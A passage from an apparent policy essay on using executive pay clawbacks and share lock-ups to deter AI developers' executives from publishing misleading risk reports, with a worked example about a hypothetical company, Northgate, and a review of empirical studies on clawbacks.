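| June 2029 | Ordinary vesting | $20 million | $26 million | $46 million |
| June 2029 | 60% locked for four years | $32 million | $12 million | $44 million |
| June 2031 | Ordinary vesting | Nothing | $52 million | $52 million |
| June 2031 | 60% locked for four years | $24 million | $24 million | $48 million |

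In June 2029, under ordinary vesting, she has sold 120,000 shares for $18 million and still holds 80,000 vested shares worth $8 million. Northgate has to demand the money and the vested shares from her, and sue if she refuses. It can cancel the 200,000 unvested shares with a board vote. By June 2031 everything has vested, so the company would have to sue for the whole amount, whereas with a lock-up it could still cancel half.

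The totals are slightly lower with the lock-up because she has sold fewer shares at the inflated price. The company gives up a little in exchange for much easier recovery. She may also have paid tax on the $18 million. If the rate was 40%, she has only $10.8 million left, before spending any of it.

The rule on how much pay the company takes back matters just as much. A clawback that takes only the $20 million gain cannot deter her by itself, because in the worst case she keeps the $40 million she would have had anyway. If the clawback takes the whole award, she can be honest and keep $40 million for certain, or lie and end up with either $60 million or nothing. She is then better off being honest if the chance that she is caught and the company recovers everything is above one in three. That is higher than the chance of about 10% that was enough in the earlier calculation with a prison sentence,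 but the company would not have to prove a crime.

### What studies of clawbacks have found

Many American companies adopted clawbacks voluntarily before the SEC required them. *The Effects of Firm-Initiated Clawback Provisions on Earnings Quality and Auditor Behavior* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2012) found that these companies corrected their accounts less often after adopting them. Their auditors also charged lower fees, which suggests that the auditors considered the accounts less risky.

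Fewer corrections could mean that managers made fewer errors or that they admitted fewer. Pyzoha (2015), in *Why Do Restatements Decrease in a Clawback Environment?*, tested the second explanation in an experiment with financial executives. Those with more incentive pay at stake were less willing to agree to a correction, but a strong auditor reduced the effect. Both explanations may be partly right, because auditors charged lower fees in the earlier study, which is some evidence that accounts improved.

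The same four researchers also reported in 2015 that after a company adopted a clawback, its managers manipulated the accounts less but did more to improve profits by changing the business, for example by cutting research. The total amount of manipulation did not fall. Cohen and colleagues described a similar switch after Sarbanes-Oxley.

Managers can also switch to figures that the clawback doesn't cover. *The Effect of Voluntary Clawback Adoption on Non-GAAP Reporting* (Kyung, Lee and Marquardt, 2019) found that companies with clawbacks more often published adjusted profit figures alongside their official accounts, and that these adjusted figures became less reliable.

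All these companies chose to adopt a clawback, and they may have been improving their reporting at the same time for other reasons. Still, the studies of displacement suggest that a clawback for AI should cover the formal risk report and every other published statement about the same risk. Otherwise, Northgate could put a cautious rating in the report and a reassuring one in a blog post or the system card. The clawback should also apply to a developer that skips a required test, or Northgate could protect its executives' pay by cancelling the third trial in advance.

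### Hidden errors, higher pay and founders' shares

The most serious objection is that a clawback gives an officer a reason to hide the mistake. In the example, Northgate's chief executive would lose $46 million if the company corrected the report in June 2029. No leniency rule should spare her from the clawback, because she knew the truth when she signed. The correction will therefore probably have to come from someone else.

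Her subordinates' pay can give them a reason to report the omission. The head of testing, for example, keeps her own shares if she discovers the omission and reports it promptly, but risks losing them if she helps to hide it. An outside evaluator with access to the test records could fill the role of the strong auditor in Pyzoha's experiment.

Companies might also raise pay to compensate for the risk. If an honest officer faced a 3% chance of wrongly losing a $40 million award, another $1.2 million would cover her expected loss. Shareholders would pay for this, but it would not cancel the deterrent, because she would receive the extra money whether or not she lied. If the company paid it in shares, she would have more to lose.

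Higher salaries are a bigger problem, because a clawback on bonuses and shares doesn't apply to them. The Bank of England hoped that its lighter deferral rules would encourage banks to pay more in bonuses and less in fixed salary, which implies that strict rules can have the opposite effect. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) finds, using a mathematical model of a bank, that moderate deferral can make a manager take more care over risk, but very long compulsory deferral backfires because the bank responds by giving her weaker incentives. An AI regulator should therefore not lock up shares for 20 years just because a catastrophe might take that long to happen.

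A clawback is weakest against founders. Gerut values the stake of each of Anthropic's seven founders at up to $30 billion. At that upper value, the $505 million in awards that Dario Amodei received in 2026 equals less than 2% of his stake, so taking back all of it would hardly change his wealth. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, though the pledges are not legally binding. A founder who plans to donate the money may care less about losing it, or may care just as much because of what the donation would fund.

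Section 304 offers a partial answer, because it allows recovery of trading profits on any of an officer's shares in the company, however she acquired them. A similar rule for AI would stop founders from profiting by selling shares while a report was misleading. The law could also bar them from selling for several months after each report, to give evaluators time to check it.

Neither measure would affect a founder who never sells shares and mainly wants to stay in control. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% vote comes from a special share with no economic value, held by a company they organised, so they would keep the vote even if they gave away their fortunes. Dina reports that when an interviewer asked Altman whether he did the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true" than money. For executives like these, a ban from the job is a more credible threat than any loss of pay.
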